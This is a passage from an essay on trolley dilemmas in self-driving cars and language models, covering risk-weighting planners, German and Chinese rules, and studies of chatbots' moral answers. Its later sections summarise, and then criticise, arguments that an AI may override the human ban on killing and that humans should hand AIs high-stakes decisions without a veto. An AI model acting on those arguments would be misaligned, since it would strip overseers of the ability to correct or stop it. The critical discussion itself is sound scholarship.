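- **Total risk:** the average risk to everyone should be as low as possible.
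- **Equality:** the differences between people's risks should be as small as possible.
- **Worst harm:** the greatest harm that anyone might suffer should be as small as possible, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** the risk to people who helped to create the danger counts for somewhat less, though never for nothing.

The planner ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics. Responsibility depends partly on whether someone has broken a traffic rule and partly on what they are driving, so the driver of a heavy vehicle bears a little of it even if they have done nothing wrong. The principle is meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But a car cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software will never have all the information needed to judge responsibility.

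They compared the ethical planner with a selfish version that protected only its own vehicle and a standard version that ignored risk, using 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The highest risks to pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the vehicle were significantly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the highest risks to the vehicle itself were similar. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to other road users was about the same with both planners. Because there were few accidents and the planner estimates risks imperfectly, the lower calculated risks are not yet evidence of fewer injuries.

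*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners usually assess risk from the vehicle's own perspective. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, so researchers can compare how the car behaves when it minimises a cyclist's risk and when it minimises its own.

### Five people at 0.3 or one at 0.9

Suppose an empty car can brake and stay in its lane, with a 0.3 chance of killing all five people ahead, or swerve, with a 0.9 chance of killing one person beside the road. Swerving minimises the expected number of deaths (0.9, compared with 1.5 for braking), but braking minimises the chance that anyone dies.

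| What the car minimises | Braking | Swerving | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of deaths | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | swerve |
| Largest risk to any one person | 0.3 | 0.9 | brake |
| Chance that anyone dies | 0.3 | 0.9 | brake |

The disagreement doesn't depend on these exact figures. If swerving still has a 0.9 chance of killing the one, braking leads to fewer expected deaths only when its chance of killing the five is below 0.18, but it carries the smaller individual risk whenever that chance is below 0.9. Between 0.18 and 0.9, the car's choice depends on which quantity its developers programmed it to minimise.

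The same example shows how much the choice depends on the weights in Geisslinger's planner. The average risk to the six people is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25 if the car brakes and 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15 if it swerves. Each person would face these same risks if he did not know which of the six he was, so both the total-risk principle and the argument from ignorance favour swerving. For equality, the planner adds up the differences in risk between all 15 pairs of people and divides by 15. Only the five pairs that include the person beside the road differ, so braking scores 5 × 0.3 ÷ 15 = 0.1 and swerving scores 5 × 0.9 ÷ 15 = 0.3, which favours braking. The worst-harm principle ignores probability, so it produces a tie because somebody could die on either path.

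If nobody bears any responsibility and the principles have equal weight, braking scores 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and swerving scores 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45, leaving out the worst harm, which adds the same amount to both. The car chooses the lower score and brakes. If total risk counts twice as much as equality, both options score 0.6, and if it counts for more than that, the car swerves. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave the weights open, because they think society should agree on them and different countries might choose differently. The dispute about whether five lives count for more than one therefore becomes a choice of weights, which somebody has to make before the car leaves the factory.

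The formulas also leave out whether a collision is the means of saving others or a side effect. They include only probabilities, harms and degrees of responsibility. If the risks were equal, a car that saved others by shunting a smaller vehicle into the path of a lorry would score the same as one that hit that vehicle while swerving to safety. Anyone who thinks it is worse to use people as a means would have to add a term for it.

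### Whether the dilemma helps engineers

Many people who work on vehicles think engineers should ignore trolley dilemmas. One reason is that real dilemmas are rare, or at least that nobody has shown them to be common. Awad and colleagues admit that their frequency is extremely hard to estimate, since drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. Another reason is that a car is unlikely to detect that it is in a dilemma. It would have to establish that it cannot stop, that it will hit one of two groups, and that it can still steer well enough to choose between them. A car with that much information and control could usually have avoided the situation by slowing down earlier. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues have raised these objections and proposed testing vehicles for common sense in ordinary driving instead.

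The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich likewise focuses on mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing or turning across oncoming traffic. Each involves only a small risk, but a manufacturer's cars will make the same manoeuvre in the same way millions of times, so a slightly worse rule can cause more deaths than strange emergencies do. He also thinks the dilemma leads people to give a moral answer to a partly political question, namely how people who disagree about morality can share a road.

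In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix criticises researchers who use dilemmas as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing programs. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers have not agreed on any for trolley cases. A program that agrees with the Moral Machine's majority has only matched an opinion poll. An engineer could easily mistake the 98.2 per cent accuracy in the voting experiment for moral correctness, because "accuracy" usually means getting things right.

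The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues that the dilemma is relevant to self-driving vehicles even if no car ever meets a trolley case, because such cases can help us find moral principles that also apply to real collisions. Awad and colleagues add that a rule for emergencies is necessary even if cars rarely use it. This is true, but it doesn't show how much effort the rule deserves compared with improving the brakes.

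LaCroix's objection and Keeling's defence are compatible. The example with 0.3 and 0.9 is as artificial as any trolley case, and would make a poor test because neither answer is known to be correct. But it exposes a conflict between reducing total risk and protecting the person most at risk, which also arises when a car decides how much room to leave a cyclist. An expert group of the European Commission took a similar view in 2020, as Geisslinger and colleagues report, by treating dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk. The example also supports the critics in part. If the car's estimate for braking is 0.3 but the true figure is 0.15, a rule that minimises expected deaths will make it swerve when it should brake, and better estimates might then save more people than a better principle.

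### What the rules require

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister published rules for automated driving (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The commission put human life above animals and property. It prohibited distinguishing between the victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features, which iMOVE Australia summarises as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. This rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine results. The commission also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. It left open the possibility of programming vehicles to harm fewer people.

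Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save a larger number of people on the ground. In an interview with Just Auto, a member of the commission said that programming a car to reduce casualties is different, because the state would be deciding to kill particular passengers, whereas the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. That is a fair description of the programmer's position, but the car's sensors detect particular people at the moment of the crash. The odds also differ from person to person, since someone who never travels by car gains less from a policy of swerving onto the pavement.

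The German parliament turned some of these ideas into law in 2021, when it amended the road traffic act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). In the version in force in May 2026, a vehicle that drives itself without a driver must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
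3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weight them further by personal characteristics.

A system that used the Moral Machine's average weights would fail the third condition, because those weights include age and gender. Geisslinger's planner ignores such characteristics, although a court might have to decide whether giving less weight to people who break traffic rules is compatible with the act. The act does not appear to forbid sparing the larger group, since counting people is different from weighting them by personal characteristics, but it has no rule about numbers that would require it. In the example above, either braking or swerving could arguably comply.

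The act treats slower decisions differently. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor and sends the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and stop safely. The programmed rule therefore applies only when there is no time to ask a person. The vehicle's keeper must also store data about accidents and near misses, which can help investigators establish what happened.

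China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for automated driving research and development on 23 July 2025. They cover systems from simple emergency assistance to full automation (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, 2025). In *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, Li (2025) reports that they prioritise protecting human life inside and outside the vehicle, and that in an unavoidable accident the system should actively look for ways to minimise harm. Minimising harm could mean causing the fewest expected deaths, but a manufacturer could also read it as limiting the worst harm to any one person. In *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, Wang (2025) quotes Gong Ke, a member of the ethics subcommittee involved, as saying that innovation must consider "the public's values and ethical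 concerns", which is a weaker requirement than putting those values to a vote.

Other rules set a general level of safety without addressing dilemmas. A 2020 United Nations framework, quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues, requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A manufacturer can meet such a standard with a good safety record over millions of miles, regardless of whom its cars would hit in the rare case where hitting someone is unavoidable.

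## What language models answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually reply when someone asks whether to throw the switch, and researchers have compared many of their replies with people's. Nobody has to write a rule for these replies in advance, as engineers do for a vehicle that cannot avoid a collision. A model learns to continue text from an enormous amount of writing, including decades of argument about trolleys, and its makers then train it further to give helpful and harmless answers.

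In an early comparison, *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and saving more lives, though their preferences tended to be more extreme. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected answers of this kind. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. A model's reply to a single wording of a dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how it judges that dilemma.

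### A leaning towards "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The preprint used 22 dilemmas, a representative sample of 285 Americans, and the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3; the later work also covered GPT-4o. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias when someone judges a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

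In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change the recommendation even when the act stayed the same. A model with this tendency may answer "no" to both "Should I throw the switch?" and "Should I leave the switch alone?" According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people showed no such tendency.

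Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more models, including some newer ones, in *OMIT the Action*. They ask about each dilemma twice, reversing what will happen if nobody intervenes. In their example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In one version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver asks, and the model must say whether to ask him. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that favours a quick death should answer yes and then no, while one that favours sparing the deer should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, because the model recommends inaction whatever the result, and two yeses as action bias.

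They used GPT-5 to rewrite dilemmas from an existing collection in this form and got 657 usable pairs. They then had GPT-4.1 mini answer each pair as five different moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of these personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The table gives the results for nine of the thirteen models they tested.

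| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
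| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 answered no both times more often than the older GPT-4o. Size made a clearer difference. In each of three model families, the larger version had the lower rate. The thirteen models tested do not include the leading models of autumn 2026. The rates apply only to dilemmas chosen because they divide opinion. The eight models in the main test averaged about 30 per cent on these dilemmas, but 17 per cent on a random sample from the full set of 657.

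The earlier study helps to reveal a flaw in the test. "No" always means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question gets the same score as one that tends towards inaction. Adding versions in which "yes" means inaction would distinguish these two tendencies.

It is also debatable whether answering no to both questions is always a mistake. Someone might refuse to turn a trolley from five people towards one, because that would be killing, yet think she has no duty to stop a signalman who is about to turn it. She would then answer no both times by applying the distinction between killing and letting die. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that acting or refraining is morally better. But the models' answers changed so much with the instructions that it would be hard to attribute them to a settled principle of this kind.

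In the main test, the models could answer only yes or no. When Lee and colleagues asked them to think step by step first, the average rate of double noes fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Asking them to state a moral principle first lowered it to 21 per cent. In both conditions, however, double yeses became more common, so part of the improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another. Asking a model to argue against its first answer raised the rate of double noes to 40 per cent. Asking it to imagine the reversed case, which is roughly what a philosopher would recommend, gave the worst result, raising the average rate to 57 per cent and the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 6 to 68 per cent.

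### Telling a model which principle to follow

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, found the opposite tendency in OpenAI's models. They put 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, each at least 25 times. On average the models chose to intervene in 64 per cent of their answers, compared with 52 per cent for people. Some of the human answers came from visitors to neal.fun, a website that offers absurd trolley problems for entertainment, and these visitors may not represent the public. The two studies used different dilemmas and questions, so they do not contradict each other, but together they rule out any simple claim that language models are too passive or too ready to sacrifice people.

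Engel and colleagues, who are legal scholars, mainly wanted to know whether a judge could make a model follow the principle the law requires. One instruction described human dignity as absolute and ruled out weighing lives against each other. Another was to save as many lives as possible, and a third was to balance dignity against the number of lives. The next table shows how often the two newer models chose to intervene, averaged over all 41 dilemmas.

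| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and numbers | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 barely responded to the instruction about dignity, and in the Switch Case it turned the trolley whatever it was told. The newer o3-mini followed the dignity instruction closely but responded to the balancing instruction almost as if it had received none. GPT-3.5 declined to choose in 69 per cent of answers under the dignity instruction and 80 per cent under the balancing one. All three models are now old, but Engel and colleagues concluded that every new version needs testing again, because nothing in the public documentation would have warned a judge about any of this behaviour.

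Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave shorter instructions to fourteen models from six companies, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models answered 27 scenarios from the neal.fun collection, either without guidance or with an instruction to follow one of nine outlooks. Without guidance, they pulled the lever in 66 per cent of cases. Naming utilitarianism raised this to 82 per cent, but naming deontology, the family of views that includes side constraints, lowered it only to 63 per cent. Under deontology, 14 per cent of the explanations contradicted the answer, the highest rate for any outlook. For example, a model might say that one must never harm the innocent and then pull the lever.

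The scenarios are a strange mixture, with bribes, lobsters and sentient robots, so how often a model pulls the lever is a poor measure of whether it follows any moral theory. The comparison with the public also needs care, because the paper gives conflicting figures. All the models said they would sacrifice themselves for five people. The paper's table of votes shows that 38 per cent of the website's visitors made the same choice, but its text gives the figure as 82 per cent.

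Checking whether a model follows a clear ranking of rules is easier than checking whether it follows a named philosophy. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, with and without a ranked list of rules. One list put minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another put a ban on direct physical harm to a human above minimising the number of humans harmed. The first list requires pushing the man off the footbridge, and the second forbids it.

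In the Switch Case, all ten models pulled the lever in more than 90 per cent of runs. On the footbridge, nine of them chose not to push in more than half their runs, even when the first list required pushing. They followed the list even less often when saving five meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or cutting up a patient for organs. Across all the dilemmas and lists, every model had cases where it chose the wrong option by the list's standard both with and without the list. These made up 14 per cent of cases for Mistral Small and 27 per cent for Command-R 7B.

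Singh and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which rewards models for avoiding text that resembles harm. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same models before and after such training. Not every refusal is a fault. Many people would be relieved that a chatbot won't recommend killing a patient just because a user has ranked some rules, and Singh and colleagues say that real systems should keep safeguards of this kind. Other failures are harder to excuse. In one case, the list ranked humans above robots, but Command-R 7B's answer was to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that they could help rescue people later. This study did not test any leading models either.

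### Causal structure or a familiar story

The models in the CORDA study distinguished the switch from the push, as most people do. *A moral Turing test* reports a similar pattern in two versions of GPT-3.5. The models may be responding to whether a death is a means or a side effect. But their training data also includes many texts in which people approve of the switch and condemn the push, and they could reproduce those opinions without working out what causes what. They could also be responding to other differences between the stories, such as the lever, which appears in only one of them.

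GPT-4's answers in the study by Engel and colleagues count against the inference. Without any instruction, it pushed the man off the bridge in only about 6 per cent of runs and declined to choose in half. Yet it always chose to remove the healthy patient's organs, although that death is just as much a means to saving others. The lever may explain this too. Engel and colleagues added a sentence to stories without a trolley so that all of them ended in a similar choice, and their example is "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." If the surgeon's story ended like that, GPT-4 may have been responding more to the lever than to the surgery.

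A better test changes one detail of a story and keeps the rest the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran such a test on 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Each story offers a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to free hostages. They added a phrase that stated the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. To avoid the problem Oh and Demberg found, they asked each question in three formats and both orders, ten times each.

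Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rules strictly in the original stories shifted about as much as the others. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect on the models, whereas 132 people who judged 20 of the stories responded most to family ties. A model could agree with people about the original stories and still react differently to the changes. None of these changes affects whether the victim's death is a means, but some sensitivity to them is reasonable, because a person may owe more to her own child than to a stranger, and a clearly stated benefit is a reason to act.

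In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues used a language model to turn diagrams of causes and effects, much like the causal models described earlier, into 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The versions differed in whether the harm was a necessary means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all judged harm less permissible when it was a means. Whether the agent acted made no clear difference. This is the best evidence here that models respond to the causal role of a harm and not just to the mention of a footbridge, although both models tested are now obsolete.

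*MoCa*, a 2023 study by Allen Nie and colleagues, took stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked language models to make causal and moral judgements about them. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but the models weighed factors such as whether someone had broken a norm or whether a harm was avoidable quite differently from people.

After a language model gives its verdict, researchers could also ask it whether the five would have survived if the trolley had missed the one person. In a causal model, this question tests whether hitting that person is a means of saving the five. The correct answer is no in the Loop Case, but it becomes yes if one sentence is changed so that the side track no longer rejoins the main one. A language model that answers correctly for both tracks and still gives the same verdict has identified the difference without treating it as decisive,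 as the students in Göttingen may have done. If it answers incorrectly, its verdict cannot rest on an accurate account of the causes, even if the verdict sounds sensible.

### Grading the reasons

Most research has graded only the models' verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as a majority opinion or an expert's judgement. Only 33 asked for any justification. Thirteen tested whether instructions could steer models towards a different moral view, and three tested whether models requested more information when they needed it.

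Snoswell and colleagues raise the same objection as LaCroix, that there is often no single correct answer to grade against. They also point out that the morally important facts in test stories have already been picked out. A trolley story contains the five, the one, the switch and little else, while someone giving advice in real life has to notice what matters among many irrelevant details. They therefore want researchers to use realistic, unfiltered material and to ask whether a model reasons well, stays consistent, can adopt different moral outlooks when asked, and reaches a verdict that a reasonable person could accept. Under this approach, a model could receive a good grade whether it defended turning the trolley or leaving it alone.

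Good reasoning is easy to imitate. Lee and colleagues looked at dilemmas where a model had first answered no twice and then answered again after reasoning step by step. Language about moral principles appeared in 61 per cent of the records where the new answers were consistent, and in 62 per cent of those where the model had switched to answering yes twice. A grader who rewarded the mention of principles would have rewarded both almost equally. The contradictions that Ding and colleagues found also show that a model's explanation need not be what produced its answer. A safer test is to change a fact that the explanation relies on and see whether the verdict changes. If a model's explanation is that turning the trolley is permissible because the workman's death does not help the five, the model should at least reconsider when the track loops back and his death does help them.

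These tests also require answers that a chatbot need not normally give. Lee and colleagues told the models not to refuse or hedge, and Ding and colleagues told them that they must answer. By contrast, in the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, and to avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks models to describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several. A forced yes or no may show which way a model leans, but researchers would have to let it answer freely to check whether it follows these rules.

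## Arguments for and against letting a machine decide

A machine decides a trolley case only if its verdict takes effect without a person's approval, as when a self-driving car swerves. A chatbot that says "yes" when asked about throwing the switch is only giving an answer. Whether a machine should have the power to decide is a separate question from which verdict is right. Someone can think the bystander should throw the switch and still object to a machine doing it, while a person who is unsure about the switch might still prefer a machine to a bystander who could panic.

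### Speed and even-handedness

One argument for the machine is that people are sometimes too slow:

1. Some choices between lives leave only a second or two.
2. A person cannot compare the options in that time, so he will react blindly or not at all.
3. A machine can compare them.
4. Acting on a quick comparison is better than reacting blindly.
5. The machine should therefore make these choices.

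The fourth premise is the weakest. A quick comparison is reliable only if the estimates behind it are, and a car that wrongly predicts it cannot stop may swerve into someone when a startled driver would have braked. Even with good estimates, the argument covers few cases. The surgeon in the Transplant Case has hours to decide, and a hospital may have weeks to decide how to share out a scarce drug. When there is no time, people can still choose the rule beforehand and leave the machine only to apply it.

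Choosing beforehand has an advantage of its own:

1. People can publish a rule, test it and criticise it before it harms anyone, which they cannot do with a bystander's impulse.
2. A machine applies its rule in the same way whoever is on the track, while a person may favour a friend.
3. Choices about who dies should follow an even-handed rule that anyone can inspect.
4. A machine with such a rule should therefore make them.

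Premise 2 holds for a short program but not for every machine. A language model has no written rule for trolley cases, and relabelling the options can change its answer. A short program repeats any mistake in its rule. A prejudiced rule harms more people than one prejudiced bystander does, because it applies wherever the company sells its cars. But an error that every car shares is easier to find than a million drivers' separate errors, and one update can correct it. The argument supports written rules more than machines, since a hospital committee can follow a written rule too.

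### A ban for corruptible people

Another argument for the machine begins with a defence of the human ban on killing one person to save five. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on artificial intelligence, suggests that people need the ban because they run on "corrupted hardware". He thinks evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. When someone with this bias feels certain that breaking a rule would benefit everybody, the feeling is poor evidence that it would. He will do less harm if he refuses to murder even when murder seems to be for the best. From this Yudkowsky draws a conclusion about machines:

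1. If killing one person really has the better outcome, it is right.
2. People often misjudge whether it has, because evolution biased them in their own favour.
3. People therefore get better results by obeying a ban on killing than by judging each case.
4. A well-designed AI would not have this bias. Its estimates would also be well calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which it gives a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time.
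5. Such an AI therefore need not obey the ban, and may push the man off the footbridge if nothing else will save the five.

On this view, the ban is a precaution against a particular bias, and creatures with another bias would need a different rule. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen, so they would need a rule that they should help themselves even when doing so seemed to harm others.

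He would, however, expect a superintelligent AI to find a better third option. If it could not, it should consider how people would react to seeing or hearing about the killing, and a lone AI among humans would also have to consider whether they might learn from its example. He says he does not push people in front of trains himself, but if the AI still judged it wiser to push the man, he would not take this as a sign that something had gone wrong with it.

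Anyone who accepts a side constraint will reject premise 1. The young man in the clinic could object as strongly to an infallible surgeon as to a fallible one, because in his view the ban exists to protect patients, not to correct surgeons' miscalculations. Premise 2 also fits the seizure of power better than the footbridge, where the person pushing gains nothing. A consequentialist can accept premise 1 and defend premise 2 by saying that a ban must be simple and general to work, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 4.

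Yudkowsky defended that premise by arguing that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation, which would no more appear by itself in a friendly AI's code than its transistors would bleed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly finds no intrinsic reason why AI systems would want to dominate people, since developers and users select them for being helpful. But a language model learns its behaviour from human writing instead of having it coded line by line, so it can pick up human habits. Some language models, for example, have shown more omission bias than people. Omission bias is not corruption by power, but the result shows that a machine can have a human bias without having evolved. A developer would therefore have to test for corruption too, and could not rule it out just because a machine has no genes.

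A system without selfish goals can also do harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* identifies the practical problem as an AI that harms other people while pursuing the goals its user gave it, and recommends built-in guardrails. A guardrail against harming people is much the same as the ban that Yudkowsky would exempt the machine from.

The people who build the AI are corruptible too. They choose its goals, decide whether it has passed its tests and profit from selling it. If a person should distrust his conviction that a murder would serve the common good, an engineer should distrust his conviction that his product may be allowed to commit one. Yudkowsky could answer that engineers decide in advance, when others have time to check their work, and without knowing whom the rule will kill. This helps only if the people who check have no stake in the answer. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, people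 should keep the ban on such killing in their machines until evidence from someone other than the builders shows that the machines are well calibrated.

### Handing over more than the switch

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further. The author, a utilitarian who blogs under that name, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. It proposes that people eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral philosophy and revise their values as they learn. In outline:

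1. Advanced technology will confront people with decisions that are very hard, very important and often urgent.
2. AIs can become more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and faster.
3. When one party judges better than another, giving the worse judge a veto makes decisions worse.
4. Once AIs meet certain conditions, people should therefore let them make most of these decisions, without a human veto.

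The conditions for letting AIs decide are demanding. People would need strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. The AIs would also have to be good at philosophy, intelligent enough for the decisions they would make, and willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise stable in what they want. Finally, they would need a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says that current AIs lack consistent preferences, so the essay does not support letting one of them decide today.

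In support of premise 3, the essay compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The result of a chess game shows who chose the better move, but nothing that happens after a man is pushed off a bridge shows whether pushing him was right. The essay suggests asking philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could judge how well an AI argues, but they disagree about the footbridge case and could not confirm that its answer was right.

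Bentham's Bulldog also expects that people will least want to follow the AIs' most valuable advice, for instance about the suffering of wild animals, and that a veto would therefore block the most important corrections. That may be true, but people would also resist the advice of an AI whose values were subtly wrong, and a veto would block that advice too. Whether the veto does more good than harm depends on how sure people can be that the AI meets the conditions.

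One objection to handing power to AIs is that it may be irreversible, and the AIs might lock in narrow values of their own, fixing them so firmly that nobody can change them later. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control carries the same danger, because people have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. According to the essay, there is no obvious reason why human control that may later pass to AIs is less risky than AI control that may later pass back to humans. The essay recommends training AIs to be wary of lock-in and, if the handover comes early, keeping a legal process by which people could take power back.

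People who wait too long to hand power to AIs can still do so next year, but if they hand it over too soon, they can recover it only if the AIs comply with the legal process, so this safeguard is least reliable when people need it most. Rules for machines in trolley cases are easier to undo, because a manufacturer can withdraw a rule after a bad death, provided people still control the manufacturer.

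### Who answers for the death

Opponents of letting machines decide often ask whom the dead person's family could hold to account. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" of this kind in 2004, for machines that learn from experience, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Applied to the trolley, the argument is:

1. If a decision kills someone, somebody must be answerable for it.
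2. A machine cannot be answerable, since it makes no sense to blame or punish it.
3. Its makers and users are not answerable either, because they neither made the decision nor could have predicted it.
4. Nobody is therefore answerable for a death that such a machine decides on.
5. People should not let machines make decisions of this kind.

Premise 3 is too strong. A carmaker cannot predict that its car will hit a particular cyclist, but it knows that some of its cars will face such choices and that it has given them a way of choosing. People can be responsible for a risk they knowingly created even if they could not foresee exactly what would happen. The philosopher Martin Peterson takes this view in Texas A&M's *The ethics of AI*. He agrees that a machine cannot be morally responsible and concludes that if it causes harm, its developers or users are to blame.

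Peterson's colleague Glen Miller describes responsibility as distributed among developers, users, companies and regulators, but this does not identify anyone in particular to blame, and each of them can point to the others. A legislature can settle legal liability in advance by making the manufacturer pay regardless of who was at fault. This ensures compensation, but a victim's family may also want an explanation from the person who made the choice. It is doubtful that meeting this wish is worth more deaths. If a machine would kill half as many people as human drivers do, few of the people it would save would rather be killed by a driver who could answer for it.

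### Deciding without moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons in 2015 on the ground that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does what a good soldier would do. Peterson likewise says that an AI may reach the same decisions as a person but that "the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways". A version for the trolley dilemma is:

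1. Someone who decides that a person will die should do so for moral reasons, such as the value of the lives at stake.
2. A machine does not act for moral reasons. It only computes an output.
3. Its decision is therefore defective even if a good person would have decided the same.
4. People should not leave decisions about life and death to something whose decisions are always defective in this way.

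Defenders of machines could dispute premise 2, but premise 4 is easier to attack. Kamm would permit a driver to turn the trolley even if he does it because he wants his enemy dead. If it is permissible to turn the trolley for a bad reason, it is probably permissible to turn it for no reason.

The objection is stronger as an argument about whom to appoint. A railway could refuse to hire the hateful driver and still agree that, once he is in the cab, he may turn the trolley. But it would mainly fear what he might do on another day. If it could be certain that he would always steer as a good driver would, its remaining objection would hardly justify hiring a kinder driver who made more fatal mistakes. A machine that follows a rule can also serve other people's moral reasons. When a parliament requires cars to put human life above property, it does so for moral reasons, and a car that complies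 serves those reasons whether or not it has any of its own.

### What people lose by delegating

The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether people lose something morally important when they leave certain decisions to AI, even if the AI decides well. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview published by a research fellowship programme, she gives the examples of governing ourselves and writing one's own wedding vows. She also considers a right to a human decision, which could have two foundations. One is its consequences, such as accountability and the chance to plead one's own case. The other is that people may be the kind of beings about whom only another person should make certain decisions. Her remarks suggest the following argument, although she presents them as questions:

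1. Some decisions are worth making ourselves even if a machine would make them better.
2. Deciding which of several people will die is one of them, because of what we owe one another as persons.
3. By letting a machine decide, people therefore lose something that better results do not replace.

The first premise is plausible, but the wedding vows do not support the second. A clumsy vow harms only the couple. If a person at the switch makes more mistakes than a machine would, those mistakes kill people on the tracks, who may not think that having a human decide justifies the extra deaths. Eggert's two foundations also apply to different cases. Nobody can plead with a driver in the second before a collision, but a patient waiting for an organ can plead with a hospital committee. The right to a human decision would protect that chance to plead even if committees were no better than machines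 at predicting who will survive.

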